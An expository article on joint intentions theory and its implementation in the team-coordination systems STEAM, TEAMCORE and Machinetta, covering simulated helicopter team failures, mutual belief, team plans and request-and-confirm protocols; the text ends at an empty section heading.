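# Team proxies built on joint intentions theory: STEAM, TEAMCORE and Machinetta

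## Joint intentions theory and the team failures that led to STEAM

Joint intentions theory describes what the members of a group must believe and want, about one another as well as the task, for their actions to count as teamwork. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed it around 1990, in a formal logic meant to cover both people and machines. In 1997, Milind Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* presented STEAM ("a Shell for TEAMwork"), a set of rules that software agents can use to put the theory into practice. It was followed by TEAMCORE and Machinetta, two generations of team proxies, which are programs that handle coordination on behalf of individual team members, some of whom may be people. The difficulty behind all of this work is that each team member sees only part of what is going on, and sooner or later something happens that the plan did not cover.

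### The helicopter failures of 1995–96

Tambe's group was building synthetic pilots for a commercial simulator used in military training, where people and hundreds of programs could take part in the same battle. In one task, called Attack, a company of up to eight helicopters flies from home base to a holding point. One or two scouts go ahead to look over the battle position. When the scouts report back, the others move up, fire missiles from behind cover, regroup and fly home. Each pilot was a separate copy of Soar, a general architecture for building intelligent agents, loaded with rules for its own job. The programmers wrote the coordination plans by hand. After scouting, for example, a scout ran a plan only to inform the waiting helicopters.

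With two or three pilots and few enemy vehicles this was good enough. Then the companies grew, expert human pilots began to specify harder missions, and the teams started to break down in demonstrations and exercises. Tambe lists nine of the breakdowns, among them these:

- An engagement with the enemy ended abnormally, and the commander flew home alone, abandoning the rest of the company at the battle position.
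- The company waited at the holding point while a single scout flew forward. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.
- One pilot processed its orders before the others did and set off for the battle position while its teammates were still at home base.
- While the company was evading an enemy vehicle, one pilot destroyed the vehicle with gunfire and informed nobody, so the company planned a long detour around a threat that no longer existed.
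- Every helicopter ran out of ammunition, and the company failed to infer that the mission could not go on.

The group first responded by writing more coordination plans, one for each failure. Two other failures on the list show why this could not work. In one, only the scout reached the holding area because all the others had crashed or been shot down, yet it scouted the position and then waited for them. In the other, the initial orders assigned no scout, and the whole company waited for a report that no one would send. These two failures and the crashed scout were versions of the same mistake, but a plan written for one would not fix the others. The programmers had no general account of the mistake, so they could not list such cases in advance. They had to see each failure in a run before they could write a plan for it. Every increase in scale brought new failures, and plans about scouts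 and holding points were of no use in another domain.

Tambe traces the failures to the pilots' programs, which represented only each pilot's own activities. "Engage the enemy" and "hide behind the ridge" were the same kind of item in a pilot's hierarchy, although the first is done by the company and the second by one helicopter. Activities divided among pilots, such as scouts scouting while the rest wait, had no proper place in the hierarchy because no single pilot does the whole activity. As a result, when a pilot stopped engaging, nothing in its program represented that it was leaving an activity other pilots were still part of.

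### A convoy and ordinary traffic

Joint intentions theory is about what a pilot leaves when it leaves a team activity. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts drivers in ordinary traffic with drivers who decide to go somewhere as a convoy. Drivers in ordinary traffic act at the same time, and signs and rules coordinate them, but nobody would call this teamwork. The convoy drivers are a team. The obvious explanation is that they share a goal and know that they share it.

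Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, argue that this is not enough. Suppose A and B are driving in separate cars, and A is to lead B until B knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and each knows this of the other. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he will believe the goal is impossible and, being rational, give it up. Nothing in the arrangement stops him from driving off without telling B why. Similarly, if B recognises his street, his goal is met and he can pull over without telling A.

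The convoy would still be fragile if both drivers were more considerate. If A makes an unexpected turn, B may wrongly conclude that A has given up leading. If B stops with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. Even if A is prepared to stop whenever B does, B may not realise this, and may keep driving a faulty car because he fears A will take his stopping to mean that he knows the way home. Such doubts can go on to any depth, and they can start without any actual failure if each driver thinks a private change of mind is possible. Levesque and colleagues use this argument against earlier accounts that built joint intentions from individual intentions plus mutual belief in them, including one by the philosophers Tuomela and Miller. The commander who flew home alone was in the same position as driver A.

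### The joint persistent goal

The repair depends on the notion of mutual belief. Write E(p) for "everyone in the team believes p". The team mutually believes p when E(p) holds, and E(E(p)), and E(E(E(p))), and so on without end. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses a puzzle that shows how the first level differs from the full series. Two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own, so both know that at least one of them is muddy. But as far as Alice knows, she might be clean, and then Bob would see no mud, so she does not know that Bob knows. If their father tells them both together that at least one of them is muddy, they learn nothing new about the mud, but his announcement supplies all the missing levels at once. Telling each child the same thing in private would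 not have helped.

Levesque and colleagues show that a team's commitment cannot be defined by taking the definition for an individual and replacing "he" with "the team" and "believes" with "mutually believes". An individual has a persistent goal p if he believes p is false, wants it to become true, and goes on wanting it until he believes that it is true, that it never will be, or that his reason for wanting it has gone. In the team version, p must remain a mutual goal until the team mutually believes one of these things. But if one member alone discovers that p is impossible, he must drop the goal, so it stops being mutual before the team mutually believes that p is impossible. This violates the definition, so no team whose members can find things out separately could ever have had such a commitment. Letting the goal lapse whenever mutual belief in it lapses would not solve the problem,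 because any passing uncertainty about a teammate would then dissolve the agreement.

Their solution is to weaken what members may expect of each other. Tambe restates the result for a team of any size. Here p stands for the completion of some team action and q for a background condition that gives the action its point. The joint persistent goal JPG(team, p, q) holds if and only if:

1. all members mutually believe that p is currently false;
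2. all members have p as their mutual goal, meaning that they mutually know that they want p to be true eventually;
3. all members mutually believe that, until they mutually know p to be achieved, unachievable or irrelevant (irrelevant because q is false), they mutually believe that each of them holds p as a *weak achievement goal*.

A team member holds p as a weak achievement goal if it believes that p is false and wants p to become true, which is an ordinary goal. A member also holds p as a weak achievement goal if it has privately discovered that p is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant, and has committed to making this the mutual belief of the team.

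The second possibility matters most. A member who finds out that the goal is dead may stop pursuing it, since no one can sensibly pursue what he thinks impossible, but he must tell the others. Strictly, the joint persistent goal lapses as soon as one member gives p up, but his weak goal survives as a duty to inform the others. They could only ever assume that he either wanted p or was going to tell them why not. So if B stops his car, A does not conclude that B has dropped the goal, and assumes he is following until he signals that he knows his way.

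A joint intention is a joint persistent goal to complete a team action while mutually believing throughout that the team is doing it. The mutual belief requirement excludes teams that succeed by accident and gives members a reason to signal to each other as they work. Levesque and colleagues read the "uh-huh" and "okay" of ordinary conversation as such signals.

Two results from the same paper bear on software. First, a joint persistent goal implies an individual persistent goal in each member. This answers the philosopher John Searle's question of where individual intentions come from if a joint intention is more than their sum, given that only individuals act. Second, each member keeps working on p even after losing track of the others, and even on suspecting that someone has already given up. The paper defends this apparently wasteful persistence on the grounds that a member working in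 vain can count on a teammate to tell him so, whereas a team whose members all quit at the first doubt would get nothing done. It compares the situation to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the choice that is safest for each player gives both a bad result.

In the case of the returning commander, let p be the completion of the engagement. In the original program, "engage" was an item in the commander's own hierarchy. When its termination rule fired, the commander moved to the next item, which was to fly home. Suppose instead that the company holds a joint persistent goal for p, and the commander comes to believe that the engagement cannot continue. (For a program, a belief is a fact stored in its memory.) Its teammates have not stored this fact, so there is no mutual belief, and the commander now satisfies only the second condition for a weak achievement goal, which requires it to make the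 fact known to them. It broadcasts that the engagement is over. The other pilots record this, the joint commitment ends for all of them together, and the company can start its next activity. In STEAM the flight home is also a team activity, which the company enters by exchanging requests and confirmations, so the commander cannot start it alone. The pilot that shot the enemy vehicle has the same duty to inform its teammates, because its success has made the detour irrelevant.

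The crashed scout is a harder case, which the theory only partly covers. The theory requires whoever discovers that the goal is unachievable to inform the others, but a crashed scout cannot do so. The survivors have to notice the loss and work out what it means for the team. Their joint commitment gives them reason to watch for anything that makes the goal unachievable, but its definition does not specify that losing the only scout does so, while losing one of six shooters may not. Tambe had to add explicit statements of how a team activity depends on its members' roles. With these, a company whose only scout has crashed concludes that the mission has failed and returns to base.

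Tambe reports that STEAM avoided almost all of the earlier teamwork failures in benchmark runs of Attack, and he names the rule that addresses each of the nine he listed. He knew of these nine when he designed the rules, so it is unsurprising that the rules cover them. It is more interesting that a few general principles handled all nine without a separate patch for each.

### Agreeing on a way to do it

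Team members can be fully committed to a joint goal and still undermine each other's efforts. Suppose every pilot in a company is jointly committed to reaching the battle position unseen, but half of them keep low in the eastern valley while the others try to draw the enemy into that same valley. Nobody has dropped the goal or concealed a discovery. The conflict is possible because a joint persistent goal commits members to achieving p without specifying how. Nick Jennings, who had built a system for managing electricity transport on the same theory, had already noticed that team members could follow separate solution paths that cancel each other out.

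SharedPlans, the rival theory of the time, deals with this directly. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) sets out a revised version of the theory, in which a group has a collaborative plan only if its members mutually believe in a common *recipe*, a set of actions that amounts to doing the task when carried out under stated constraints. In the paper's running example, Kate and Dan are cooking dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. They need a full shared recipe only for the dessert. Kate can leave the details of the lasagna to Dan as long as she believes he has some way of making it and they do not both need the same pan at the same time.

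The theory defines a group plan recursively. The group's plan for the dinner contains a group plan for the dessert and individual plans for the rest, each subject to its own conditions. Plans may be partial, since people start cooking before they have settled everything, and steps that nobody has yet taken on are called unreconciled. An agent can also have an attitude toward someone else's action, called *intending that*. Kate intends to make mushroom puffs, but she also intends *that* Dan's lasagna succeed, which gives her a reason to help, keep out of his way, or tell him something he needs to know. These three features let Grosz and Kraus do without any irreducible joint intention, and they claim that their account is more general than that of Levesque and his co-authors.

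STEAM builds on joint intentions and arranges them in a hierarchy, as SharedPlans would suggest. The company forms a joint intention for its mission and, when it reaches the engagement, forms another beneath it for that step. A subteam's step requires a joint intention within the subteam, and a single pilot's step requires an ordinary individual intention. Because the members agree on the next step at each level, they avoid the confusion that occurred in the eastern valley. Pilots who aren't involved in a step need to know only whether their teammates intend to carry it out. If a step is unreconciled, the team forms a joint intention to replan, under which a member can take over the vacant role.

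For practical reasons, Tambe combined joint intentions and SharedPlans in STEAM's approach to communication. Suppose a pilot agent learns that the current step is finished. Under SharedPlans, it would reason that it intends the team to do the next step, that the team cannot do so without knowing this one is over, and that it should therefore tell them. Under joint intentions, the duty to tell the team is part of the commitment, so the program can skip this reasoning. But that duty covers only the fact that a step has ended. A scout must also report where the enemy is so that the shooters can choose good positions, and SharedPlans handles this better. STEAM lets the designer declare that a later step depends on a certain piece of information, and the scout then attaches the enemy's coordinates to its announcement. This takes less reasoning than deriving the need, but the designer must anticipate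 the dependency, which brings back a little of the hand-work the theory was supposed to remove.

### Can a team ever have mutual belief?

In one of the listed failures, two helicopter companies were accidentally using the same radio channels. Interference blocked the first message from one of the commanders, and that commander's company hung indefinitely. This failure differs from the others because the means of establishing mutual belief, on which the whole theory depends, had failed.

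Halpern and Moses had proved that a group cannot attain common knowledge where communication is not guaranteed. Common knowledge is their term for the endless series E(p), E(E(p)) and so on, with knowledge in place of belief. In their example, two divisions of an army sit on hilltops on either side of an enemy and will win only if they attack together. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may catch. The first general sends word to attack at dawn, but he cannot rely on the plan until he hears that the message arrived. The second general sends an acknowledgement, but he cannot know that it got through, and without it the first may not attack. A third message helps the second general but leaves the first in doubt. Each delivery adds one level to the series, and no finite number of deliveries yields every level. Halpern and Moses also show that a group can attain common knowledge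 only in a system that supports strictly simultaneous action, which practical distributed systems cannot guarantee.

Levesque and colleagues knew of the coordinated attack problem but assumed, for simplicity, that the correct mutual belief is always attainable. A footnote suggests that the members could use the clause q to agree in advance that the commitment ends on an expiry date or in case of an unresolvable disagreement. However, the members must still come to believe mutually that the clause applies, so announcing a disagreement by radio raises the same problem. An expiry date works better, as long as the members' clocks agree, because everyone can check it without a message.

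If a STEAM team leader hears no response within a time limit, it repeats its message. This would probably have rescued the company that hung, but it does not get round the proof, because it does not produce mutual belief in the strict sense. Tambe acknowledges this, calls the general problem notoriously difficult and leaves it to future work. He also holds that theories of teamwork were never meant to be implemented directly, by a theorem prover for instance, and should serve as "a specification for agent design". Grosz and Kraus say the same of their theory. An engineer then approximates the specification as closely as the equipment allows.

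This reply is reasonable, within limits. The proof concerns common knowledge, which has to be true, whereas the theory requires mutual belief, which programs can hold on the strength of an assumption. Halpern and Moses themselves discuss how a system can safely treat a fact as common knowledge, even though strictly it is not, if its members will never encounter anything that contradicts the assumption. STEAM makes a similar assumption. Each pilot keeps its own copy of what the team is supposed to believe, and a broadcast updates the copies as though everyone had heard it. As long as the radio works, the pilots encounter nothing that contradicts this.

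*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) points out that joint intentions theory does not claim to produce optimal teamwork or prescribe a precise policy for reaching mutual belief. Jennings's agents announced success as soon as they believed the goal was achieved, whereas STEAM's agents first weigh the communication overhead. Both policies conform to the theory, as does complete silence if all members can see for themselves that the goal is achieved. The theory therefore specifies a departing member's obligation to the team, but not how much the member should communicate to meet it.

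### Objections to the account itself

Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, argue that a team does not need mutual belief unless its members have to act simultaneously. In their example, General Y finds an enemy too strong for her to defeat alone. She sets traps along its line of retreat, leaves a soldier behind to brief General Z, who is due the next day, and moves on. Before Z arrives, Y receives a false report that he has been captured. Z then arrives and attacks, and the traps complete the enemy's defeat. The two generals defeated the enemy together, but they never mutually believed that they were doing so, because Z did not know about the enemy until he arrived, and by then Y thought the plan had failed.

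Each of the generals did have the right belief at the moment of acting. Friedenberg and Halpern call this *action-stamped common belief*: every member believes p whenever it is acting for the group, believes at those times that the others believe p whenever *they* are acting, and so on at every level. They prove that this is necessary and sufficient for a property they take to mark joint behaviour, namely that each agent, when it acts, believes that all the members will do what they are supposed to do. The proof is short, and they remark that it works for any proposition in place of that one. The theorem's strength comes from requiring the property at every point of the model, and so in every situation an agent thinks possible. Readers who doubt that real teams share so much background will find the theorem less impressive than the example of the generals.

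Requiring mutual belief can still stop a team from acting. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, rescuers enter a collapsed building and brace the roof so that a robot can lift it off, but the robot arrives hours late. If its designers have built in the standard requirement, the robot must allow that the rescuers may have lost hope in the meantime, so it finds no mutual belief and does not start. For the helicopters, the weaker belief might be enough when a scout flies ahead and the company follows, because these actions happen in sequence, like the traps and the attack. But when the helicopters set off or attack together, they act simultaneously, and even Friedenberg and Halpern hold that simultaneous action requires the full series of beliefs.

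Other philosophers dispute different parts of the definition. Blomberg argues that people can act together intentionally without mutual belief about each other's *intentions*, since an agent may wrongly think that the others have some other purpose and still rightly expect them to do their parts. If so, the second condition of the joint persistent goal, a mutually known common aim, is too strong. Friedenberg and Halpern find the argument compelling but see no conflict with their own result, which concerns what members will do and leaves open why they do it. Ludwig also denies that joint action requires common belief. Friedenberg and Halpern reply that he is considering a much broader class of actions, including cases in which no one needs to be sure that the others will play their part. Pilots in a helicopter company do need to be sure, because one pilot's defection can strand the rest. Roy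 and Schwenkenbecher propose an even weaker condition, "pooled knowledge", arguing that rational agents who have it will find some member to act as coordinator. STEAM is designed with a coordinator, a team leader that starts each joint commitment and whose choice settles any disagreement.

Joint intentions theory has also been criticised for its foundations. Joint commitment extends Cohen and Levesque's earlier theory of individual intention, which defines an intention, in four steps, as a special kind of persistent goal. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) calls that theory much cited but rather complicated, and notes that none of the later logics of belief, desire and intention adopted the four-step definition, treating intention as a basic notion instead. It adds that Cohen and Levesque never analysed the "other reasons" for which an agent may give up a goal, though later work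 repaired some of the theory's shortcomings. The joint version has the same gap, because its clause q can hold any reason at all. This matters less to a programmer than to a logician, since STEAM does not need to derive an agent's reasons for stopping when the designer writes the stopping conditions into each team plan.

### From STEAM to the proxies

In STEAM, which dates from 1997, each agent contained the rules of teamwork (283 of them in the helicopter domains) alongside its rules for flying. *Evolution of a Teamwork Model* (2005) traces the use of these teamwork rules from air combat and robot soccer to two applications published in 2003, teams that support human organizations and teams for rescue response. From 1999, the TEAMCORE system moved the rules out of the agent into a separate wrapper, and from 2003, Machinetta rebuilt the wrapper as a lightweight Java program for larger teams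 and for people who want to influence the coordination. Such a wrapper is called a proxy. It is attached to one robot, software agent or person and coordinates with the other members' proxies on that member's behalf. Because the proxy keeps the commitments and exchanges the messages that a joint intention requires, the member can be a software helicopter pilot that was never programmed for teamwork or a person who doesn't know the theory.

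## How team plans are represented

A team plan records which goals an agent shares, with whom, and under what conditions each goal counts as achieved, unachievable or irrelevant. Without this record, an agent can't follow the rule that it must tell its teammates when one of those conditions holds. The rules of teamwork stay the same across applications, but a programmer has to write new team plans for each one, and STEAM, TEAMCORE and Machinetta differ a good deal in what that involves.

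### Team operators in STEAM

Soar agents act by selecting operators. An operator is similar to what other systems call a reactive plan, which an agent starts in response to the situation rather than at a fixed point in a script. Precondition rules determine when the agent may select an operator, application rules determine what the operator does, and termination rules determine when it ends. Applying a complex operator means opening further operators beneath it. STEAM adds the *team operator*, which has the same three kinds of rules but represents an activity that a group carries out together.

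In an attack, "execute mission" and "engage" are team operators. Every pilot selects "employ weapons", an individual operator, beneath "engage". The whole company shares a single team operator, "wait while battle position scouted", under which the scouts scout the position and everyone else waits. The designer declares that this operator needs both roles.

An agent names who will execute an operator when it invokes the operator, so the operator's definition doesn't include a team. The agent can name itself, a subteam or the whole team. The operator runs as an ordinary individual operator if the agent names itself, but if it names a group, the members form a joint intention. The designer can therefore write the helicopters' flying operator once and use it whether a company's orders are to fly to the battle position together or to split into subteams.

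Each agent keeps a private state for its individual operators. It uses a *team state*, Tambe's term for its copy of the beliefs the team is assumed to hold, for its team operators. The team state usually starts with the team's members, possible subteams, available communication channels and leader. In the Transport domain, where helicopters carry troops, it also includes the coordinates of the landing zone. An agent in a subteam can keep another state for that subteam.

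To keep the members' copies of a team's state consistent, STEAM allows only a team operator that represents that team's joint intention to change it. When a pilot spots a tank, it records the sighting privately at first. The sighting enters the team state during the shared activity, normally with a broadcast. Without this restriction, a pilot could revise the team's shared beliefs on its own.

In 1994, Elizabeth Sonenberg and colleagues proposed transforming a team plan, before execution, into a separate plan for each role, with the necessary messages already included. An agent running such a plan needs no concept of a team. Tambe deliberately avoided this transformation because he wanted agents to have access to the team's goals as they acted, so that they could reason about those goals and judge whether a message was worth sending. Jennings's system for electricity transport represented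 joint activity explicitly, but Tambe thought it was limited to two levels, a joint goal and a joint plan. STEAM's hierarchy can be as deep as the task requires.

### How far the rules carried over

Separating plans from teamwork rules saves work only if the rules can be reused. Tambe applied STEAM in two domains besides Attack, called Transport and RoboCup. In Transport, escort helicopters meet transport helicopters at a link-up point and protect them on the way to a landing zone and back. His group entered a team of simulated players in RoboCup, an international soccer tournament for robots and programs.

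| Domain | Largest team | Rules per agent | STEAM rules among them | Team operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 8 | 1,575 | 283 | 17 |
| Transport | 16 | 1,333 | 283 | 14 |
| RoboCup | 11 | 454 | 110 | 11 |

The transport domain reused all 283 rules and needed no new ones for coordination or communication. The soccer players used 110, which Tambe reports as 38% reuse. He attributes the lower figure to the players' weak spatial reasoning and poor tracking of others on the field. They could not recognise the opposing team's play, or even notice when a teammate failed to complete a pass, so the rules for monitoring roles, repairing team activities and detecting threats had little information to use. The soccer team was still at an early stage, and Tambe thought reuse might rise as the players improved.

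His explanation is plausible, and it implies that the rules are only as general as the information agents can give them. The complete reuse in Transport is weaker evidence of generality than it looks, because Attack and Transport both involve helicopter teams in the same military simulator. The percentages measure how much of the rule set was reused, not how well a team performs.

Tambe also estimated how many plans it would take to reproduce STEAM's coordination by hand. Each of the 17 team operators in Attack would need two plans to set up the commitment and one to end it, or 51 in all. Well over a hundred might be necessary if the agents also had to judge, case by case, whether to communicate. He acknowledged that a programmer could reduce the number by finding generalizations, but replied that STEAM already consists of such generalizations. The TEAMCORE papers repeat the argument with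 larger programs and arrive at hundreds of plans. These are the developers' estimates, and nobody built the hand-coded version for comparison.

### Team-oriented programs in TEAMCORE

STEAM was designed for agents that the programmer could alter. In 1997, Tambe favoured building teamwork into an agent's architecture over adding a layer on top of a finished agent, at least where joint goals were deeply nested and kept changing. He cited Barbara Grosz's view that capabilities for teamwork "cannot be patched on". Two years later, his group wanted to form teams from programs that other laboratories had written, and it might not be able to change their code.

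TEAMCORE adds teamwork to an existing agent by wrapping it in another complete agent. The wrapper runs on Soar and contains the STEAM rules and the team plans, so the joint goals can still be deeply nested. It cannot sense or act in the domain, so it has to request every flight or route from the agent it wraps. The programmer assembles the team from outside, using a *team-oriented program*. Gil Tidhar had used the term since 1993 for a framework of joint plans and organizational structures, though he gave little attention to reusing agents built on different architectures.

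*Toward Team-Oriented Programming* (Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues, 1999) describes a team-oriented program as having an organization hierarchy and a plan hierarchy. The organization hierarchy is a tree of teams, subteams and individual roles, with the capabilities each requires. The plan hierarchy breaks the team's overall goal into smaller ones and assigns each to a team or role in the organization. For each goal, the programmer states the conditions for taking it up and for considering it achieved, unachievable or irrelevant. The programmer also states any constraints on order, such as requiring one subteam to be in position before another starts.

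The program leaves out the messages that start and end plans, because the wrappers generate them. It also leaves out how each agent does its job. The lowest level of the plan hierarchy consists of goals such as "plan routes", and the programmer assumes that whoever fills the role knows how to achieve them. The same program can therefore run with different agents, as long as they have the right capabilities.

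A capability description is like a function signature in programming. It lists the tasks an agent can perform, each task's inputs and outputs, and constraints such as units of measurement. The route planner's entry, for instance, has one task, which takes a start point and an end point in latitude and longitude and returns a list of points. A helicopter's entry includes flying in formation, which takes a distance in metres, an angle in degrees and a relative altitude in feet. It also includes monitoring tasks, such as watching the status of another helicopter.

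In the 1999 system, the programmer assigned agents to roles in a graphical editor, which showed plans, organization and agents side by side. If the programmer tried to give the route planner the job of obtaining orders, the editor compared the capabilities and crossed out the icon. The full language for describing capabilities did not exist yet, so the system could not assemble a team by itself at run time.

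*Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members* (2000), by Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues, describes a later version with a component called Karma, short for Knowledgeable Agent Resources Manager Assistant. Karma receives the finished program from the editor, with its roles still empty. It searches for agents with the relevant expertise by querying naming services and "middle agents", which are programs that help agents find one another. Karma, the developer or both then assign the agents it finds to the roles. Each agent gets a proxy, and the proxies execute the program. Karma then records how the agents perform, including their average, shortest and longest response times, and gives these figures to the proxies in later runs.

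### The evacuation program

The group's main demonstration was a rehearsal of a military mission to evacuate civilians from a threatened area. A human commander enters the locations of the civilians, safe areas and other key points. Simulated helicopters must then fly to a landing zone, pick up the civilians and bring them out, while avoiding known obstacles and newly reported threats.

The team had eleven agents. One was QuickSet, an interface through which the commander gives orders. Another was a route planner from Carnegie Mellon University, and a third was Ariadne, a database engine that supplies information about threats. The other eight were helicopter pilots, four flying escorts and four flying transports. The programs came from several laboratories, were written in different languages and ran on two operating systems. None had teamwork abilities of its own.

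The program has a hierarchy of 18 joint goals in the 1999 paper and about 40 team plans in the 2000 paper. Neither paper explains whether the program had grown or the group had changed how it counted. The 1999 paper is also inconsistent about the size of the team, and at one point refers to sixteen helicopters.

The program begins with a goal called Evacuate, which belongs to the whole team. Its first step, processing the commander's orders, also belongs to the whole team because everyone needs the result, but a single role, filled by QuickSet, obtains the orders. QuickSet's proxy requests the orders from QuickSet and passes them on. Similarly, in the route step, the route planner's proxy submits a request, waits for the reply and sends the new route to the rest of the team.

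The helicopters then fly the route. At the landing zone, the plan divides into two parallel goals, one for the escorts to hide and observe and one for the transports to pick up the civilians. The programmer has to add an ordering constraint so that the transports don't start until the escorts have reached their hiding places and begun to observe. The proxies work out which messages this requires. In the version that Tambe and colleagues describe, the proxies exchanged about 100 messages during a mission, none of which the programmer had specified.

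The route planner was the last agent to join. Pynadath and colleagues report that they added it to the organization and added a branch for routes to the plan hierarchy. They report spending most of their coding effort on its message formats and the constraints on its task. The teamwork rules already covered most of the communication. This supports their claim that the programs are easy to modify, but the new branch was very simple, and they say the claim still needs more rigorous experiments.

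A team plan can also be *optional*, meaning the proxies may skip it if it is not worth the time. The programmer marked two of the 40 evacuation plans as optional, so the proxies can choose among four sequences. To compare them, the proxies use the programmer's estimates of Pr(s′ | s, p), the probability of ending up in state s′ after executing plan p in state s, and U(s, p), the value of executing p in s. For most plans, the value is the negative of the time spent. The proxies choose the sequence with the highest expected total value.

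Route planning shows how this works. Before planning, the route either is clear or crosses a no-fly zone. Let c be the probability that it crosses one, and t the expected cost of waiting for the planner. Suppose, for simplicity, that the planner always finds a clear route and that nothing else about the route matters. The team should then call the planner only if

c × [U(clear, fly) − U(crossing, fly)] > t.

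The left side is the chance that the original route is bad, multiplied by how much worse it is to fly a bad route. If the planner is slower than its record suggests, t rises, and at some point the team does better to stop waiting and fly the route it has. The proxies recalculate only when response times change significantly, and they consider only the features of the situation relevant to the optional plans. This keeps the calculation small, and the programmer doesn't have to supply detailed probabilities for all 40 plans.

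Tambe and colleagues tested the mechanism by varying Ariadne's response time. Ariadne can report whether there are missiles along the route. If there are, the helicopters fly above the missiles' range, where they are slower. The team can also skip the query and fly high. When Ariadne took longer than 15 seconds to respond, the query took more time than the answer could save, so the proxies skipped it. Either way the helicopters stay out of the missiles' range, so the choice affects only the length of the mission. The no-fly zones are more difficult because the programmer has to decide how many extra minutes of flying time to accept to avoid one.

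### Plan templates in Machinetta

The evacuation program suits a mission whose main steps are known beforehand. In a burning city, the same kind of job keeps coming up in places nobody can list in advance. Machinetta's team plans begin as *templates*, or plans with blanks. The programmer stores them as XML, a text format for structured data. A proxy compares the conditions in each template with its beliefs and creates an actual plan when they match.

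When a proxy comes to believe that building 12 is on fire, the belief matches the trigger of the template "fight a fire at building x", and the proxy creates the plan "fight a fire at building 12". The plan's firefighting roles start out open, and the proxies must find robots, agents or people (RAPs, in Machinetta's terminology) to fill them. In one experiment, a human fire chief had input into these assignments. If building 30 later catches fire, the same template produces a second plan with its own open roles.

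A template also has conditions for ending the plan as achieved, unachievable or irrelevant, the same three cases as in joint intentions theory. For a fire, the natural choices would be that the plan is achieved when the fire is out, unachievable when the building has burned down, and irrelevant if the report was a false alarm.

### What the programmer still has to supply

| | STEAM | TEAMCORE | Machinetta |
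|---|---|---|---|
| Form of a team plan | Team operator in a hierarchy | Goal in a plan hierarchy, tied to an organization hierarchy | Template with blanks |
| Where it is kept | Soar rules inside each agent | Soar file in each wrapper, generated by an editor | XML, read by a Java proxy |
| What makes it a candidate | Precondition rules | Initiation conditions | Beliefs that match the template |
| Who carries it out | Individual, subteam or team named at run time | Roles and teams, matched to agents before the run | Open roles, filled once the plan exists |

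In all three systems, the programmer must state when a plan starts and ends and which roles it involves. STEAM's designer also estimates the cost of sending a message and the cost of failing to coordinate, and provides the knowledge that agents use to judge whether a teammate could take over a role. In TEAMCORE, the programmer must also supply capability descriptions and ordering constraints, plus probabilities and values for any optional plans.

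Even accurate descriptions of agents' capabilities were not always enough. The route planner and QuickSet gave locations in latitude and longitude, but the helicopter pilots used a different coordinate system, so the group changed the pilots' code. The route planner had originally planned routes for tanks, with points that could be less than ten metres apart. Helicopters that followed these routes flew jerkily, so the planner's designers had to change it to produce fewer points. The capability description correctly specified a list of points, but it could not express that a helicopter should be able to fly through them smoothly. The wrappers were supposed to make such changes to the agents unnecessary. Pynadath and colleagues suggest that a better system would notice these mismatches at run time and call in a translator agent.

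A missing ending condition is more serious, since the teamwork rules depend on these conditions. In STEAM's detailed procedure, an agent announces the end of a plan only when one of its private beliefs matches a condition the designer has stated. If a pilot learns something that makes the mission pointless but matches no condition, the pilot broadcasts nothing and the plan continues. A teammate's announcement would not help, because the receiving agent checks the reported fact against the same conditions before it ends the plan. TEAMCORE's proxies also use the ending conditions to decide what to ask their agents to watch for, so if the programmer leaves a condition out, no proxy will ask for the observation and the team may miss the event entirely.

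Conversely, if a condition is too broad, one member whose belief matches it can end the plan for everyone, because the teamwork rules make the whole team give up together. Similarly, if the programmer forgets the constraint at the landing zone, the general rules won't make the transports wait until the escorts are in position.

Mistakes of this kind are at least easy to correct. Military experts asked for the company in the Attack domain to evade enemy vehicles it saw en route instead of flying over them. According to Tambe, it was enough to add one condition that made the flight plan unachievable when a pilot detected such vehicles. STEAM then coordinated the end of the flight plan whichever pilot saw them first, though the programmers had to write the evasive manoeuvres. But someone still had to notice that the condition was missing. Pynadath and colleagues hoped that proxies would one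 day correct missing or mistaken constraints by learning from a team's failures, but left this to future work.

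## How a team starts and ends a plan, and when members communicate

A team plan's conditions determine when it should start and end, but each agent checks them against its own beliefs, and agents seldom learn things at the same time. STEAM therefore has team members exchange messages at the start and end of a team plan so that they begin and drop it together. Because messages also use resources, much of the design concerns when to leave them out.

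### The request and the confirmations

A team has a joint persistent goal only if its members mutually believe that each of them has the goal. In 1996, Smith and Cohen described how a team can establish this mutual belief through requests and confirmations, and Tambe adopted their method. The method relies on the *persistent weak achievement goal*, a commitment that one member can make before the team has made any. An agent with this goal is committed to the task and has the same duty to inform the others as it would under a joint commitment.

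The agent that makes the request wants the task done and wants all its teammates to commit to it. It can't guarantee either, because teammates may refuse. It must at least establish a mutual belief that it has this aim and is committed to it, so if it thinks its message didn't get through, it has to send the message again.

In STEAM, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The team leader broadcasts a request to take up the plan and makes its own individual commitment.
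2. The other members wait for this message. Then, one after another, they broadcast that they are committed too.
3. Once every member has confirmed, the joint intention is in force and the team starts to act.

If the joint intention has not formed within a time limit, the leader repeats the request.

A pilot that processes its orders early can no longer fly off to the battle position by itself, because "execute mission" is a team plan and the leader has not yet asked for it. The individual commitments matter until every pilot has confirmed. Suppose five of eight pilots have confirmed when one of them learns that the mission has become pointless. The team has no joint commitment yet, so joint intentions theory alone would let that pilot drop out without telling the others, but its individual commitment obliges it to tell them.

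In Smith and Cohen's version, a single refusal prevents the joint commitment from forming. The members might then negotiate, but Tambe leaves negotiation to future work. In STEAM, a subordinate that would have chosen a different plan conforms to the leader's choice. This is quick and suits a military company, which already has a commander, but the leader never hears the subordinate's reasons, which may be good. The leader can override only a preference, so a subordinate that believes the proposed plan is already unachievable must still tell the team.

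### The tank on the flight path

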